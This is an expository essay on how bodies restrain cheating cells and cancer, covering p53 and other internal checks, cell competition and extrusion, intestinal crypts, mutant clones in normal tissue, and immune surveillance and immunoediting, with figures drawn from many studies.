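*Pleiotropic constraints promote the evolution of cooperation in cellular groups* (Bentley, Yates and colleagues, 2022) models groups that grow from one cell to about 200 and then keep replacing cells that die. Each cell can have a cooperative trait, which slows its division but benefits the group, and a private trait, which helps the cell survive. A cell can also have a third trait that links these two, so that when a mutation destroys one, the other also fails with probability *φ*.

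If *b* is a cell's division rate and *d* its death rate, a mutant's advantage over a normal cell in the same group is

ln(*b*ₘᵤₜₐₙₜ/*b*ₙₒᵣₘₐₗ) − ln(*d*ₘᵤₜₐₙₜ/*d*ₙₒᵣₘₐₗ)

With the model's values, a cell that stops cooperating divides 20 times as fast as a normal one, so its advantage is ln 20, or about 3. A cell that loses only the private trait dies 20 times as fast, which gives it an equal disadvantage. A cell that loses both has a net advantage of ln 20 − ln 20 = 0, and it does even worse if losing the private trait means certain death, as it can when p53 triggers apoptosis.

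Each cell lived for roughly a day. Without an effective link (*φ* = 0), cheats made up a quarter of the group by about day 25. They took until about day 40 when *φ* was 0.5, and they had not reached a quarter by day 50 when *φ* was 1.

The link does nothing for a healthy cell, so it can't spread through competition within a group. It spreads because groups with the link work well for longer and found more new groups. This requires three things:

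- **Enough cell divisions.** In small or short-lived groups, cheats rarely have time to do damage. The link became important once a group went through about 5,000 to 10,000 divisions in its lifetime.
- **Some relatedness.** The link often evolved when two cells founded each group. When many unrelated lineages mixed, neither cooperation nor the link evolved.
- **Something to protect.** When Bentley and colleagues replaced the cooperative trait with a second private one, the link did not evolve.

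The link still evolved when it slightly harmed the group and when groups had a germline. Delaying reproduction until later in life made the link more valuable.

The mutation rate in the model, one loss of a trait per 10,000 divisions, is high for a single gene. Bentley and colleagues defend it by arguing that many genes affect a trait such as controlled division. They also found that halving the rate roughly doubles the number of divisions at which the link becomes important. At one mutation per million divisions, the link would then become important at about a million divisions or fewer. Building a human body takes about ten million times as many, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact rate.

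The model was a reply to *Pleiotropy, cooperation, and the social evolution of genetic architecture* (dos Santos, Ghoul and West, 2018), which argued that pleiotropy can't keep cooperation stable if mutations can break the link between the two traits. The paper added that cooperation may favour pleiotropy, rather than the reverse. Bentley and colleagues object that the earlier model did not let groups live long enough for cheats to become a serious problem. *Pleiotropy and synergistic cooperation* (Queller, 2019) accepts that a link may not last, but argues that even a temporary one can help if cooperation becomes more rewarding as more individuals cooperate. The link can then make cooperation common enough to survive after the link is gone.

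For bodies, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Both models depend on relatedness, so pleiotropy adds to the effect of shared genes rather than replacing it. Bentley and colleagues make a good case that it adds a lot in a body with trillions of cells.

It is harder to show that real links evolved for this purpose. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that genes often affect several traits for reasons unrelated to cheating. Ågren and colleagues point out that plants also link cell division to cell death, through the gene *RBR1*, and suggest that plants and animals may have evolved such checks independently. But *RBR1* is related to an animal tumour suppressor gene, so part of the link could be older than either group.

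### Disposition or enforcement?

A cell that kills itself after DNA damage follows a programme in its own genes. The thymus cells that Brennan and colleagues treated died in a dish. This self-destruction looks like a disposition, if a disposition is a tendency that works without outside checks.

The way cell suicide evolved also supports calling it a disposition. A cell that kills itself can benefit only its relatives, so cell suicide is an extreme form of the cooperation that shared genes make possible.

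The machinery of cell death is also older than multicellular bodies. Nedelcu, Driscoll and colleagues (2011), in *On the Paradigm of Altruistic Suicide in the Unicellular World*, list single-celled organisms from many groups that die in an active, genetically controlled way. They distinguish two meanings of "programmed" cell death. In the first, the body determines that a cell in a certain place will die at a certain time, as when it shapes an organ. In the second, the cell dies by following its own genetic programme, which can happen even when the cell is the whole organism. They suggest that such death may have begun in single-celled organisms as a harmful by-product of genes that otherwise help cells survive, and could later have evolved to benefit relatives.

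The case for calling the programme enforcement is that it now stops mutant cells from multiplying when shared interests have failed at the mutated gene. p53 does this in cells with an overactive *RAS* gene. Mice without p53 seem to develop normally until tumours appear, which suggests that stopping such cells is a large part of its function. If selection maintained or refined the programme partly for this reason, it meets the definition of enforcement used by Ågren and colleagues, who call it self-enforcement. *Cancer, collapse, and the politics of somatic evolution* similarly calls tumour suppressors "intrinsic policing". Engelhardt and Taborsky prefer the everyday definition, which requires one individual to force another and so would exclude the programme.

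The label "self-enforcement" fits some of these checks better than others. Repair and a temporary pause in division help the cell that carries them out, and single-celled organisms use both, so we don't need cheating to explain them. Senescence, forced differentiation and suicide end the cell's own lineage, and "self-enforcement" seems the best description of these three, as long as we remember that they depend on kinship.

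The mouse experiments seem to show different things depending on how p53 is classified. Every mouse without p53 got tumours, so if p53 counts as enforcement, shared genes are far from enough to prevent them. If p53 counts as a disposition that cells have because they share genes, the same experiments show how much shared genes can achieve. Neither interpretation accounts for the whole difference between 10 and 100 per cent, because p53 also helps to prevent mutations.

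The label doesn't affect the answers to two more practical questions, which are what would happen if relatedness fell over many generations and how a check fails. If relatedness fell, selection would stop favouring suicide, but the squid's enzymes would still benefit the squid. How a check fails depends on where it operates. *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* distinguishes checks that work within a single cell from those that rely on other cells, which is more useful here than distinguishing disposition from enforcement.

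### Losing the check

A check inside the cell depends on genes that can mutate in that same cell. According to *Whole-body MRI within a surveillance program for carriers*, about half of human tumours have a mutated *TP53*. Once a cell has a growth-promoting mutation that would trigger arrest or death, selection within the body favours cells that lose p53, the protein *TP53* encodes.

*Dysfunctional telomeres induce p53‐dependent and independent apoptosis to compromise cellular proliferation* describes an experiment on mice with an overactive growth gene, *MYC*, that normally causes lymphomas. Damaging the mice's telomeres suppressed the lymphomas completely. When the experimenters also removed one copy of the p21 gene, lymphomas returned, and every one they examined from these mice had missing or abnormal p53.

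Having two copies of *TP53* makes the check harder to lose. Suppose one division in a million disables a given copy, and mutants grow no faster than other cells. A body of 10 trillion cells would then have about 5,000 cells with no working copy if it started with two, and over 200 million if it started with one. The 24-fold rise in cancer among carriers is much smaller than this difference, partly because a cell without p53 needs further mutations to become cancerous, and partly because a growing tumour in anyone contains so many cells that one of them may well lose its second copy.

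The cells around such a mutant still have working p53, but that p53 acts on the DNA of its own cell and can't arrest or kill the mutant.

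## Checks by neighbouring cells and tissue structure

A cell that has lost p53 still needs a place in a tissue. Neighbouring cells can kill it or push it out, and many tissues shed most of their cells within days or weeks, mutant or not.

### Cell competition

In 1975, Ginés Morata and Pedro Ripoll studied fruit flies with a mutation called *Minute*, which impairs a cell's protein-making machinery. These flies grow slowly, but their organs form correctly. However, when patches of *Minute* cells grew among normal cells in the developing wing, the patches disappeared. According to *Tumour–host interactions in Drosophila*, the *Minute* cells die by apoptosis where they touch normal ones. Biologists call this cell competition. The weaker cells can live well among their own kind, but fitter neighbours cause their death and then multiply to fill the gap.

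Cells detect weaker neighbours in different ways in different tissues. *Tumor initiation and early tumorigenesis* lists physical pressure, direct contact and secreted signals. Some of the losing cells die in place, while others leave the tissue or specialise and stop dividing.

Cell competition can remove cells that might start a cancer. In flies, its triggers include a wrong number of chromosomes, faulty mitochondria and the loss of *scribble*, a gene that keeps the top and bottom of a cell distinct. Tissue made entirely of *scribble* mutants grows into a tumour, but a small patch of mutant cells surrounded by normal cells usually dies out.

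Cells win by growing and surviving well, so cell competition protects the body against mutants that grow poorly but can speed up the spread of cheats that grow well. Mutants with overactive *Myc* or *Ras* genes eliminate the normal cells around them, which *Flamingo participates in multiple models of cell competition* calls supercompetition. *Cell Competition Drives the Growth of Intestinal Adenomas in Drosophila* describes benign gut tumours in flies that lack the tumour suppressor gene *APC*. Normal cell lineages in the same guts reached only about a quarter of their expected size. Mutating p53 has a similar effect in early embryonic-type stem cells, according to *Mutation of p53 increases the competitive ability of pluripotent stem cells*.

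### Pushing cells out of a sheet

The skin and the linings of the gut and lungs are epithelia, sheets of tightly joined cells. When an epithelium gets crowded, it expels some of its living cells, a process called extrusion. The departing cell and its neighbours contract around that cell's base and squeeze it out through the top of the sheet. It then dies because it no longer receives survival signals. Most cell death in epithelia starts this way.

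Mitchell, Pardo-Pastor and colleagues (2025), in *Energy deficiency selects crowded live epithelial cells for extrusion*, found that crowded sheets of cells push out live cells that are short of energy. Crowding lets sodium into the cells, which disturbs the voltage across their membranes. Cells with enough energy restore the voltage. In a cell without enough, other channels open, and the cell loses water and shrinks, which sets off extrusion. When the group put a sheet of cells in a salty solution, the cells that shrank by about 20 per cent left the sheet, while those that shrank by about 11 per cent stayed.

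A cell can be short of energy without being damaged or a cheat. *Starvation improves epithelial fitness by selectively extruding DNA damaged cells* (Gates, Bagley and colleagues, 2026) reports that depriving an epithelial sheet of glucose or the nutrient glutamine causes a wave of extrusion that selects cells with signs of DNA damage, whereas crowding does not reliably remove damaged cells. This selection depends on p53, so a mutant cell that has already lost p53 would probably escape it.

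Normal cells also push out living *Ras* mutants in the pancreas and gut of mice. Some biologists call this "epithelial defense against cancer". It works only if the mutant leaves through the top of the sheet. According to *The role and mechanism of compressive stress in tumor*, cells with a mutated *K-Ras* gene tend to leave through the bottom instead, into the body, where they can survive and multiply. Pushing them out may therefore help a cancer begin to spread.

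### The intestinal crypt

Also in 1975, the molecular biologist John Cairns asked why fast-growing mutants don't overrun tissues that renew themselves throughout a long life. He suggested, among other things, that such tissues depend on a few stem cells whose descendants are soon lost, and that they consist of small compartments that a mutant lineage can't easily leave, both of which are true of the intestine.

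The lining of the colon contains millions of tiny pits called crypts. Each has about 2,000 cells, according to *Genetic Alterations of Metastatic Colorectal Cancer*, but only five to seven of them are working stem cells, according to *Stem cells in homeostasis and cancer of the gut*. The stem cells sit at the bottom, and their daughters move up the crypt, divide a few times, specialise and fall off within about a week. Only about one cell in 300 can therefore stay in the crypt long-term. A mutation in any other cell soon leaves the body with that cell, even if it makes the cell divide twice as fast, unless it also stops the cell from moving up and falling off.

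The stem cells themselves replace one another at random until all of them descend from just one. Suppose that when a mutant and a normal stem cell compete for a place, the mutant wins with probability *p*. If one of *n* stem cells is a mutant, the chance that its descendants take over the crypt is

(1 − *k*)/(1 − *k*ⁿ), where *k* = (1 − *p*)/*p*

A mutation that makes no difference has a *p* of 0.5, and its chance of taking over is 1/*n*, or 17 per cent with six stem cells. *Clonal biases dictate availability of colonic cancer driver mutations for transformation* (Skoufou-Papoutsaki, Kemp and colleagues, 2026) estimates a *p* of 0.7 for one cancer-related mutation in the gene *FBXW7*. That raises the chance to about 57 per cent, so normal stem cells still replace about 43 per cent of these mutants without any mechanism detecting them.

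Kang and Shibata (2013), in *Direct Measurements of Human Colon Crypt Stem Cell Niche Genetic Fidelity*, suggest that the crypt protects the body in this way, by letting chance discard mutants that would otherwise spread. But by the same formula, chance would also discard 43 per cent of *FBXW7* mutants in a pool of a million stem cells. The crypt's small size does much more to limit how many stem cells a successful mutant can take over. Averaged over failures and successes, an *FBXW7* mutant ends up with 3.4 stem cells in a crypt of six, but would end up with about 570,000 in the pool of a million. A neutral mutant would average one in both.

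A drawback of small compartments is that a harmful mutation can also take over by chance. The models in *Should tissue structure suppress or amplify selection to minimize cancer risk?* show that many tissue layouts can block either advantageous mutants or defective ones, but not both.

A mutant can spread beyond its crypt if the crypt splits in two. Skoufou-Papoutsaki and colleagues sequenced parts of five cancer genes in 76,800 normal crypts from 56 people aged 40 to 92. They estimated that 3.9 per cent of crypts with certain *KRAS* mutations split each year, compared with 1.1 per cent of crypts with neutral mutations. At those rates, one *KRAS* crypt would become about five in 40 years on average, while a neutral one would become about one and a half. Of the 18 *KRAS* patches they examined, 16 looked normal under the microscope. Cells with one damaged copy of *APC* or with common *TP53*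 mutations had no clear advantage, although both genes are important in bowel cancer.

### Mutant clones in normal tissue

The dividing cells in the lining of the oesophagus form one continuous layer without crypts, so a mutant lineage, or clone, can spread sideways until something stops it.

Martincorena, Fowler and colleagues (2018) sequenced 74 cancer genes in 844 small samples of oesophagus from nine organ donors aged 20 to 75 (*Somatic mutant clones colonize the human esophagus with age*). None had a known disease of the oesophagus, and the tissue looked normal. In middle-aged and older donors, 12 to 80 per cent of the cells had a mutation in *NOTCH1*, a gene that helps cells specialise, and 2 to 37 per cent had one in *TP53*. In the colon, only about 1 per cent of crypts in middle-aged people have a driver mutation, one that helps a lineage spread or turn into a cancer. One would expect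 this difference if crypts keep mutants from spreading, though the two tissues also differ in which mutations are an advantage.

Skin has a similar open layout. *High burden and pervasive positive selection of somatic mutations* (Martincorena, Roshan and colleagues, 2015) examined eyelid skin that surgeons had removed from four people aged 55 to 73, and found driver mutations in 18 to 32 per cent of cells and about 140 per square centimetre. The largest study so far, *Somatic mutation and selection at population scale* (Lawson, Abascal and colleagues, 2025), used cheek swabs that 1,042 volunteers sent by post. In older people, 10 to 20 per cent of cheek cells had a driver mutation.

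Very few of these clones become cancers. The 17 square centimetres of oesophagus in the 2018 study contained an estimated 3,900 driver mutations. Yet about 9,200 people in the United Kingdom are diagnosed with oesophageal cancer each year, or roughly one in 7,000, according to the Wellcome Sanger Institute. Many of those cancers arise from a different kind of tissue near the stomach.

Martincorena (2019) argues in *Somatic mutation and clonal expansions in human tissues* that this gap needs no special explanation. A cancer usually needs several driver mutations in the same cell, and most cells in these tissues have one or none. Because the clones are small, few cells can acquire the next mutation. A clone of 10,000 cells is 100 times as likely to acquire it as a clone of 100, and the effect multiplies with each further mutation the cancer needs. Anything that keeps clones small therefore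 prevents many cancers, even if it doesn't kill mutant cells.

Which gene has mutated also matters. The table compares squamous cancers, the kind that arise from these linings, with normal cells in older people. The cancers in the cheek rows are from the head and neck as a whole.

| Tissue | Mutated gene | Normal cells with the mutation | Cancers with the mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesophagus | *NOTCH1* | 12–80% | about 10% |
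| Oesophagus | *TP53* | 2–37% | over 90% |
| Cheek | *NOTCH1* | about 10% | 16% |
| Cheek | *TP53* | about 3% | 69% |

In the oesophagus, *NOTCH1* mutations are generally less common in cancers than in normal tissue. If they led to cancer, they should be more common in cancers, as *TP53* mutations are. Experiments in mice also suggest that they are fairly harmless. *Cell competition* describes mice in which cells with blocked Notch signalling replaced the entire lining of the oesophagus. A year later, the mice were healthy and had no oesophageal tumours. Once no normal cells remained, the mutant cells went back to producing dividing and specialised cells in equal numbers, possibly because the tissue had become more crowded. *Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium* reports that such mutations also impair tumour growth.

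These mutants gain at their neighbours' expense, but it isn't clear that the body loses much, so they may not be cheats in the full sense. The amount of mutant tissue in a person is therefore a poor measure of how badly cooperation has broken down.

### When mutant clones displace tumours

Harmless mutants may even protect the body. Colom, Herms and colleagues (2021), in *Precancer*, gave mice drinking water containing a mutation-causing chemical found in tobacco smoke. Ten days after the treatment ended, each oesophagus contained hundreds of microscopic tumours, some with only about 20 cells, among a patchwork of other mutant clones. Most of the tumours disappeared over the following months.

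The group first ruled out several explanations. The tumour cells were not dying by apoptosis or dividing abnormally slowly, and mice without a working immune system lost tumours just as fast. The group then switched on a mutation that blocks Notch signalling in some of the normal-looking cells around the tumours. These cells spread, and the tumours disappeared faster. When the group instead gave mice a drug that blocks Notch signalling everywhere, which removes the advantage of *Notch1* mutants, fewer tumours disappeared. Together, these results are strong evidence that competition with neighbouring clones removes tumours in these mice. Whether it does so in people is unknown.

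The size of the effect is less certain. *Precancerous niche remodelling dictates nascent tumour persistence* (Skrupskelyte, Rojo Arias and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of mice and cites the earlier experiment, but it gives the share of tumours lost as "most" in one place and "more than one-third" in another.

Competition also leaves behind the tumours that compete best. Over 98 per cent of the tumours that Colom and colleagues found after a year had mutations in *Notch1* or another gene, *Atp2a2*. Skrupskelyte and colleagues found that surviving tumours also get help from nearby fibroblasts, the cells that build connective tissue, which can form a supportive scaffold in response to the tumour. About a third of tumours had a scaffold at ten days, compared with 82 per cent at eight months. When the group placed normal epithelium on the scaffold from a tumour, the normal cells began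 to grow like a tumour.

Competition among clones may also limit mutants that have not yet formed a tumour. Clones with blocked Notch signalling always eventually displaced p53 mutants in the computer simulations reported in *Simulations reveal that different responses to cell crowding determine the expansion*. Real oesophagi still contain both kinds of clone, so a p53 mutant may have decades to acquire further mutations.

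### Plants

Plants limit the harm mutant cells can do by keeping them in place. A stiff wall surrounds each plant cell and is cemented to the walls of its neighbours, so the cell cannot crawl through the tissue. Sap, unlike an animal's blood, does not carry living cells around the body. Plants do get tumours. In crown gall, for example, a soil bacterium inserts genes that make plant cells produce growth hormones, and a woody lump forms. But the tumour's cells do not travel and settle elsewhere, as animal cancer cells can.

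A large gall can still interrupt the flow of water and weaken the plant. This is usually less dangerous than a tumour in an animal's liver or brain, because a plant has many leaves and branches and can grow new ones.

But walls also prevent neighbours from squeezing a mutant cell out of the tissue, and they don't stop it from reproducing if it arises in a growing shoot tip. Its descendants can then form a whole branch, including flowers. Several varieties of red grapefruit began as mutant branches like this.

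### Punishing, containing and making cheating unprofitable

These mechanisms affect cheats in different ways. A mechanism punishes a cheat if it responds by killing or expelling the cell. It contains a cheat if the cell survives but its lineage cannot spread far. It makes cheating unprofitable if a cell that divides faster gains few or no lasting descendants.

| Mechanism | Effect on a cheat | How a mutant can get round it |
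|---|---|---|
| Cell competition | Punishes it if it grows poorly, rewards it if it grows well | Growing faster than its neighbours |
| Extrusion | Punishes it | Leaving through the bottom of the sheet, or losing p53 |
| Shedding of short-lived cells | Makes cheating unprofitable | Staying in the tissue instead of moving up and out |
| Crypts with few stem cells | Contain it and limit its gain | Making the crypt split more often |
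| Competing mutant clones | Contain it, and displace some early tumours | Acquiring an equally strong competitive mutation |
| Plant cell walls | Contain it | Arising in a shoot tip that will flower |

Punishment depends on detecting a sign such as low energy or DNA damage, so a mutant without that sign escapes. Shedding and crypt walls act on every cell, so a mutant cannot avoid them by resembling a normal cell and has to change where it lives or how the tissue grows.

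*Cancer, collapse, and the politics of somatic evolution* calls stem-cell niches and tissue boundaries "structural enforcement". Whether they meet the definition used by Ågren and colleagues depends on why they evolved. Cairns's argument gives a good reason for selection to have maintained them in long-lived animals as a defence against fast-growing mutants. But food and waste constantly scrape the gut lining, so it also has to replace its surface cells, and a few protected stem cells can do this efficiently. Crypts could have begun as by-product enforcement and become enforcement proper later.

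In the mouse oesophagus, mutant clones displace some tumours as a side effect of competing for space. Neither shared interests nor enforcement explains this. The clones arise by mutation during the mouse's lifetime, so they did not evolve to protect the body, and they spread because they differ from their neighbours at a gene that affects growth.

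## Checks by the immune system

Cells in a tissue can act only on nearby mutants, but immune cells travel through the blood and tissues, inspect one cell after another, and can follow a tumour cell that has left its own organ. Some are the closest thing a body has to a police force, because they specialise in finding and killing other cells.

### How immune cells recognise a tumour cell

Almost every cell in the human body cuts some of the proteins it makes into short fragments and displays them on its surface, attached to molecules called MHC-I. A T cell, a type of white blood cell called a lymphocyte, has a receptor that binds only to certain fragments. The body destroys or restrains most T cells that react strongly to its normal fragments, so the rest react mainly to unfamiliar ones, which may come from a virus or a mutated gene. Biologists call fragments that result from mutations neoantigens.

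This method misses some cheats. If a mutation deletes a tumour suppressor gene, the cell has no abnormal protein to display. An abnormal protein also goes unnoticed if none of its altered fragments fit the person's MHC-I molecules, which vary between people.

A tumour cell can hide from most T cells by displaying no MHC-I, but this exposes it to natural killer (NK) cells. MHC-I on a healthy cell binds to receptors that inhibit NK cells, so when it is missing, NK cells can attack. *Targeting MHC-I molecules for cancer* calls this "missing-self recognition". According to *Comprehensive snapshots of natural killer cells functions, signaling, molecular mechanisms*, cells that resist T cells are in several cases sensitive to NK cells, and vice versa. However, *CD8+ T cells maintain killing of MHC-I-negative tumor cells* reports that some T cells, once activated, can use another receptor to kill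 tumour cells that have no MHC-I.

*Immunotherapy of chimeric antigen receptor NK cells* describes several ways NK cells kill. They release perforin, a protein that makes holes in the target's membrane, and granzyme B, an enzyme that helps destroy the cell. They also carry proteins that bind to "death receptors" on the target and trigger apoptosis. They release interferon-gamma too, a signalling protein that slows the division of tumour cells and makes them display more MHC-I, which exposes them to T cells. T cells use many of the same methods. None of these methods requires p53 in the target, so immune cells can kill a mutant cell whose internal checks have failed.

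### Mice without lymphocytes

The immunologist Macfarlane Burnet proposed that the immune system routinely finds and destroys new cancers, an idea known as immune surveillance. Biologists largely abandoned it after finding that mice born without a thymus, the organ in which T cells mature, got no more tumours than normal mice. But Robert Schreiber's group pointed out in *IFNgamma and lymphocytes prevent primary tumour development and shape tumour immunogenicity* (2001) that those mice still have some working T cells.

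Schreiber's group used mice that lacked the gene *RAG2* and so had no working lymphocytes. Some of these mice also lacked *STAT1*, a gene that cells need to respond to interferon-gamma. The group injected some animals with a cancer-causing chemical and let others grow old without it. Washington University's *Four Key Findings* gives the results.

| Mice | Tumours after the chemical | Tumours without the chemical |
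|---|---|---|
| Normal | 19% | 2 of 11 by 15 months, neither cancerous |
| No lymphocytes | 58% | 12 of 12 by 15 months, half of them cancerous |
| No lymphocytes and no *STAT1* | 72% | 11 of 11 well before 15 months, six with breast cancers |

The difference between 58 and 72 per cent was not statistically significant. Mice that had lymphocytes but couldn't respond to interferon-gamma also got tumours about half the time. Schreiber's explanation is that the two defences are steps in one process, in which interferon-gamma makes tumour cells easier to recognise and lymphocytes then kill them. But in the ageing mice, losing both defences was clearly worse than losing lymphocytes alone, perhaps because interferon-gamma also restrains tumours without help from the immune system.

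The protection varies between experiments. In *The impact of regulatory T cells on carcinogen-induced sarcogenesis*, 70 per cent of normal mice had tumours 200 days after a dose of the same chemical, while all the mice without interferon-gamma had them by day 160. Losing lymphocytes also seems less serious than losing p53, which leads to tumours much sooner, even without a carcinogen.

### Transplant recipients and people with HIV

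Organ recipients take drugs that weaken their immune system so that their T cells don't attack the new organ. HIV destroys one class of T cells. If the immune system routinely stopped all kinds of cancer, all kinds should be more common in organ recipients and people with HIV.

Grulich, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2007) combined studies of 444,172 people with HIV and 31,977 transplant recipients in *Incidence of cancers in people with HIV/AIDS compared with immunosuppressed transplant recipients*. They divided the number of cancers in each group by the number expected at general-population rates, so a value of 1 means no difference. Of 28 types of cancer, 20 were more common in both groups, but the increases varied widely.

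| Cancer | Infection involved | People with HIV | Transplant recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaposi's sarcoma | Human herpesvirus 8 | 3,640 | 208 |
| Non-Hodgkin lymphoma | Epstein–Barr virus, in some forms | 77 | 8.1 |
| Anal | Human papillomavirus | 29 | 4.9 |
| Liver | Hepatitis B and C viruses | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Skin, other than melanoma | Possibly papillomavirus | 4.1 | 29 |
| Lung | None established | 2.7 | 2.2 |
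| Bowel | None established | 0.92 | 1.69 |
| Breast | None established | 1.03 | 1.15 |
| Prostate | None established | 0.70 | 0.97 |

The two groups differ in many other ways, including how much they smoke, so weak immunity is the most likely reason for the pattern they share. More frequent medical checks can't easily explain it, because those should also have found more breast and prostate cancers. The role of weak immunity is less clear for kidney cancer, which was 6.8 times as common as expected in transplant recipients. Nearly all of them had received a kidney, and their risk was already high before the transplant.

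Later studies mostly agree. *Cancer incidence in people with HIV in Italy* (Piselli, Tavelli and colleagues, 2025) followed 17,298 people diagnosed with HIV between 1997 and 2023. Kaposi's sarcoma was 145 times as common as expected, and anal cancer was 21 times as common. Among cancers not linked to a virus, only lung cancer was more common than expected, by a factor of 1.3. Breast, bowel and prostate cancers were less common than in the general population. *Immunosuppressants/Immunomodulators and Malignancy* describes a group of 175,732 American transplants in which breast and prostate cancers were also slightly less common than expected.

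The one clear exception is *Increased Risk of Malignancy with Immunosuppression*, which followed 29,196 Texans on Medicare, the American public insurance for older and disabled people, who were taking drugs that suppress immunity. They had 1.6 times as many breast cancers and 2.8 times as many prostate cancers as expected. Most had never had a transplant, so the diseases they were taking the drugs for may have raised their risk. Frequent contact with doctors may also have led to more diagnoses.

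Virus-related cancers are an imperfect test of enforcement against cheats. When immunity is weakened, these cancers may increase because immune cells no longer kill tumour cells, or because immune cells no longer control the virus that starts the tumours. The tumour cells are also unusually easy to recognise, since many display fragments of viral proteins. A cell that became a cheat by mutation alone may differ from its neighbours in only a few of the fragments it displays.

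Skin and lip cancers might be evidence that the immune system also stops cheats that arise by mutation. Lip cancer was 30 times as common as expected in the transplant recipients whom Grulich and colleagues studied. Sunlight causes many mutations, so these tumours should have many neoantigens. But a papillomavirus or the immunosuppressive drugs could also explain the excess cancers.

Immunity may still affect breast and prostate cancer. Schreiber's mice never had lymphocytes, whereas most patients lose only part of their immunity, and as adults. The transplant studies followed people for seven to nine years on average, but common cancers can take decades to develop. People born with immune deficiencies would be a better comparison. *Does the Immune System Naturally Protect Against Cancer?* cites raised rates of stomach, breast and bladder cancer in people with one such condition, but so few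 people have these conditions that the size of the effect is uncertain.

The human evidence fits better with an immune system that mainly fights infection and also removes some cheats, although Maley and colleagues linked the system's origin to the need to remove cheats. The system still counts as enforcement if removing cheats is part of why selection maintained it. The mouse experiments make that plausible but don't show how strong such selection was.

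### Immunoediting

Immune attack is also a form of selection. If a tumour contains some cells that T cells recognise easily and others that they don't, the second kind will leave more descendants. Schreiber and his colleagues called the whole process immunoediting, an idea that has since found its way into an argument about AI training. They divided it into three phases:

- **Elimination.** Immune cells destroy the tumour before it causes any harm.
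- **Equilibrium.** Some tumour cells survive, but the immune system stops the tumour from growing, sometimes for years.
- **Escape.** Variants that the immune system can no longer control take over, and the tumour grows.

Schreiber's group tested for this selection by transplanting tumours between mice. Tumours from normal mice kept growing in other healthy mice, but healthy mice rejected 8 of 20 tumours from mice without lymphocytes. *Cancer immunotherapy in progress* notes that tumours from both sources grew equally well in hosts without lymphocytes, so poor growth does not explain the rejections. The normal mice's immune systems had probably already removed the most recognisable cells, and often whole tumours, before the transplant. The other 12 tumours grew in healthy mice even though no lymphocytes had ever selected among their cells, so many tumours may be hard to control from the start.

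Some tumours that escape the immune system have little TAP1, a protein that cells need to load protein fragments onto MHC-I. When researchers restored TAP1 in aggressive tumours from normal mice, healthy mice rejected the tumours, but mice without lymphocytes did not. The tumours still contained something that T cells could recognise and had only stopped displaying it.

The equilibrium phase is the hardest to observe, because a tumour that doesn't grow is easy to miss. *Is adaptive therapy natural?* (Thomas, Donnadieu and colleagues, 2018) cites experiments in which cancer cells stayed dormant for hundreds of days in mice with working immune systems but grew at once in mice without them. It also notes that autopsies often find small cancers in people who died of something else. The immune system may be holding these cancers in check, but a shortage of blood vessels or competition from neighbouring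 cells could also keep them small.

*Genetic immune escape landscape in primary and metastatic cancer* (Martínez-Jiménez, Priestley and colleagues, 2023) examined 6,319 human tumours and found that about one in four had a genetic change known to help cells avoid immune attack. The most common change was the loss of some of the genes for MHC-I, found in 17 per cent of tumours that had not spread and 18 per cent of those that had.

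Tumours lose genes for many reasons, so the group looked for signs that selection had favoured these losses. Mutations that cut MHC-I proteins short were more common than expected from the number of harmless mutations in the same genes. When a tumour had lost a small stretch of DNA containing one of its two versions of an MHC-I gene, the lost version tended to be the one that could display more neoantigens, a bias that random loss would not produce. No tumour had lost every copy of all its MHC-I genes, perhaps because NK cells would then have attacked it. A partial loss hides some neoantigens from T cells and leaves enough MHC-I to stop NK cells from attacking.

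Treatment can strengthen this selection. *A comprehensive review of mechanisms underlying resistance to immune checkpoint inhibitors* describes lung tumours that became resistant to drugs that boost T cells. The tumours had lost 7 to 18 of their predicted neoantigens, including some that the patients' T cells had earlier responded to.

If immune attack holds back recognisable cells, weakening the immune system should let them spread again. Chakravarthy, Pasini and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of recurrent hepatocellular carcinoma under divergent immune selection pressures*, tested this in 15 men whose liver cancer had returned. Ten had received a liver transplant and were taking immunosuppressants, while the other five had been treated with surgery alone. Neoantigens had not become more common in the transplant group. Chakravarthy and colleagues conclude that these cancers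 had escaped before the transplant, so weakening the immune system made little difference. That is plausible, but with so few patients and imperfect methods of predicting neoantigens, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The result would also be the same if the immune system had never had much influence on these tumours.

### Cancers that outlive their bodies

Cancers that pass from one animal to another are a natural test of enforcement, because a cancer cell in a new host shares no more genes with that host than an unrelated member of the species does. Its genes aren't passed on through the host's germline, so it has no genetic stake in the host's reproduction. Only the host's defences restrain it, apart from the need for the host to live long enough to pass the cancer on.

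In vertebrates, biologists know of one such cancer in dogs and two in Tasmanian devils. The dog cancer is thousands of years old and spreads mainly during mating. In experiments, it grew in healthy adult dogs for some months and then often shrank, as its cells began to display MHC-I again and immune cells moved in. It is more dangerous in puppies and dogs with weakened immunity.

Tasmanian devils pass their cancers on by biting each other, and most infected devils die. Devils can recognise each other's cells as foreign, since they reject skin grafts from other devils. Biologists had first suspected that they were too genetically similar to do so. Cells of the first devil cancer display almost no MHC-I, although they still have the genes for it, which interferon-gamma can switch back on. It is unclear why NK cells don't stop them. The second devil cancer often does display MHC-I, so a lack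 of MHC-I can't be the only thing that lets these cancers spread.

Clams, mussels and cockles get leukaemia-like cancers whose cells spread between animals through seawater. These bivalves have neither T cells nor MHC-I, and biologists have found more transmissible cancers in them than in all vertebrates together. This fits the idea that T cells usually stop foreign tumours. But bivalves also filter large amounts of water and often live crowded together, so they have more opportunities to catch a cancer.

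Occasionally, a donated organ contains undetected cancer cells, which grow in the recipient. When doctors stop the immunosuppressants, the recipient's immune system sometimes destroys the tumour along with the organ. Enforcement can therefore defeat a human cancer that shares no interests with its host.

A foreign tumour is a fairly easy target, though, because T cells react strongly to another individual's MHC-I, just as a sea squirt rejects most colonies that are not its kin. A tumour that arises in the host's own body has the host's MHC-I, so the immune system has to recognise it from a few neoantigens at most. The rarity of transmissible cancers in vertebrates is therefore weak evidence of how well the immune system controls a host's own tumours.

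### What immune attack costs the body

Healthy cells share the features that help tumours hide, so a stricter immune system would kill more healthy cells. Suppose a body of 10 trillion cells contains 1,000 that could start a tumour. If the immune system killed only one healthy cell in a million, it would destroy 10 million healthy cells, or 10,000 for every dangerous one.

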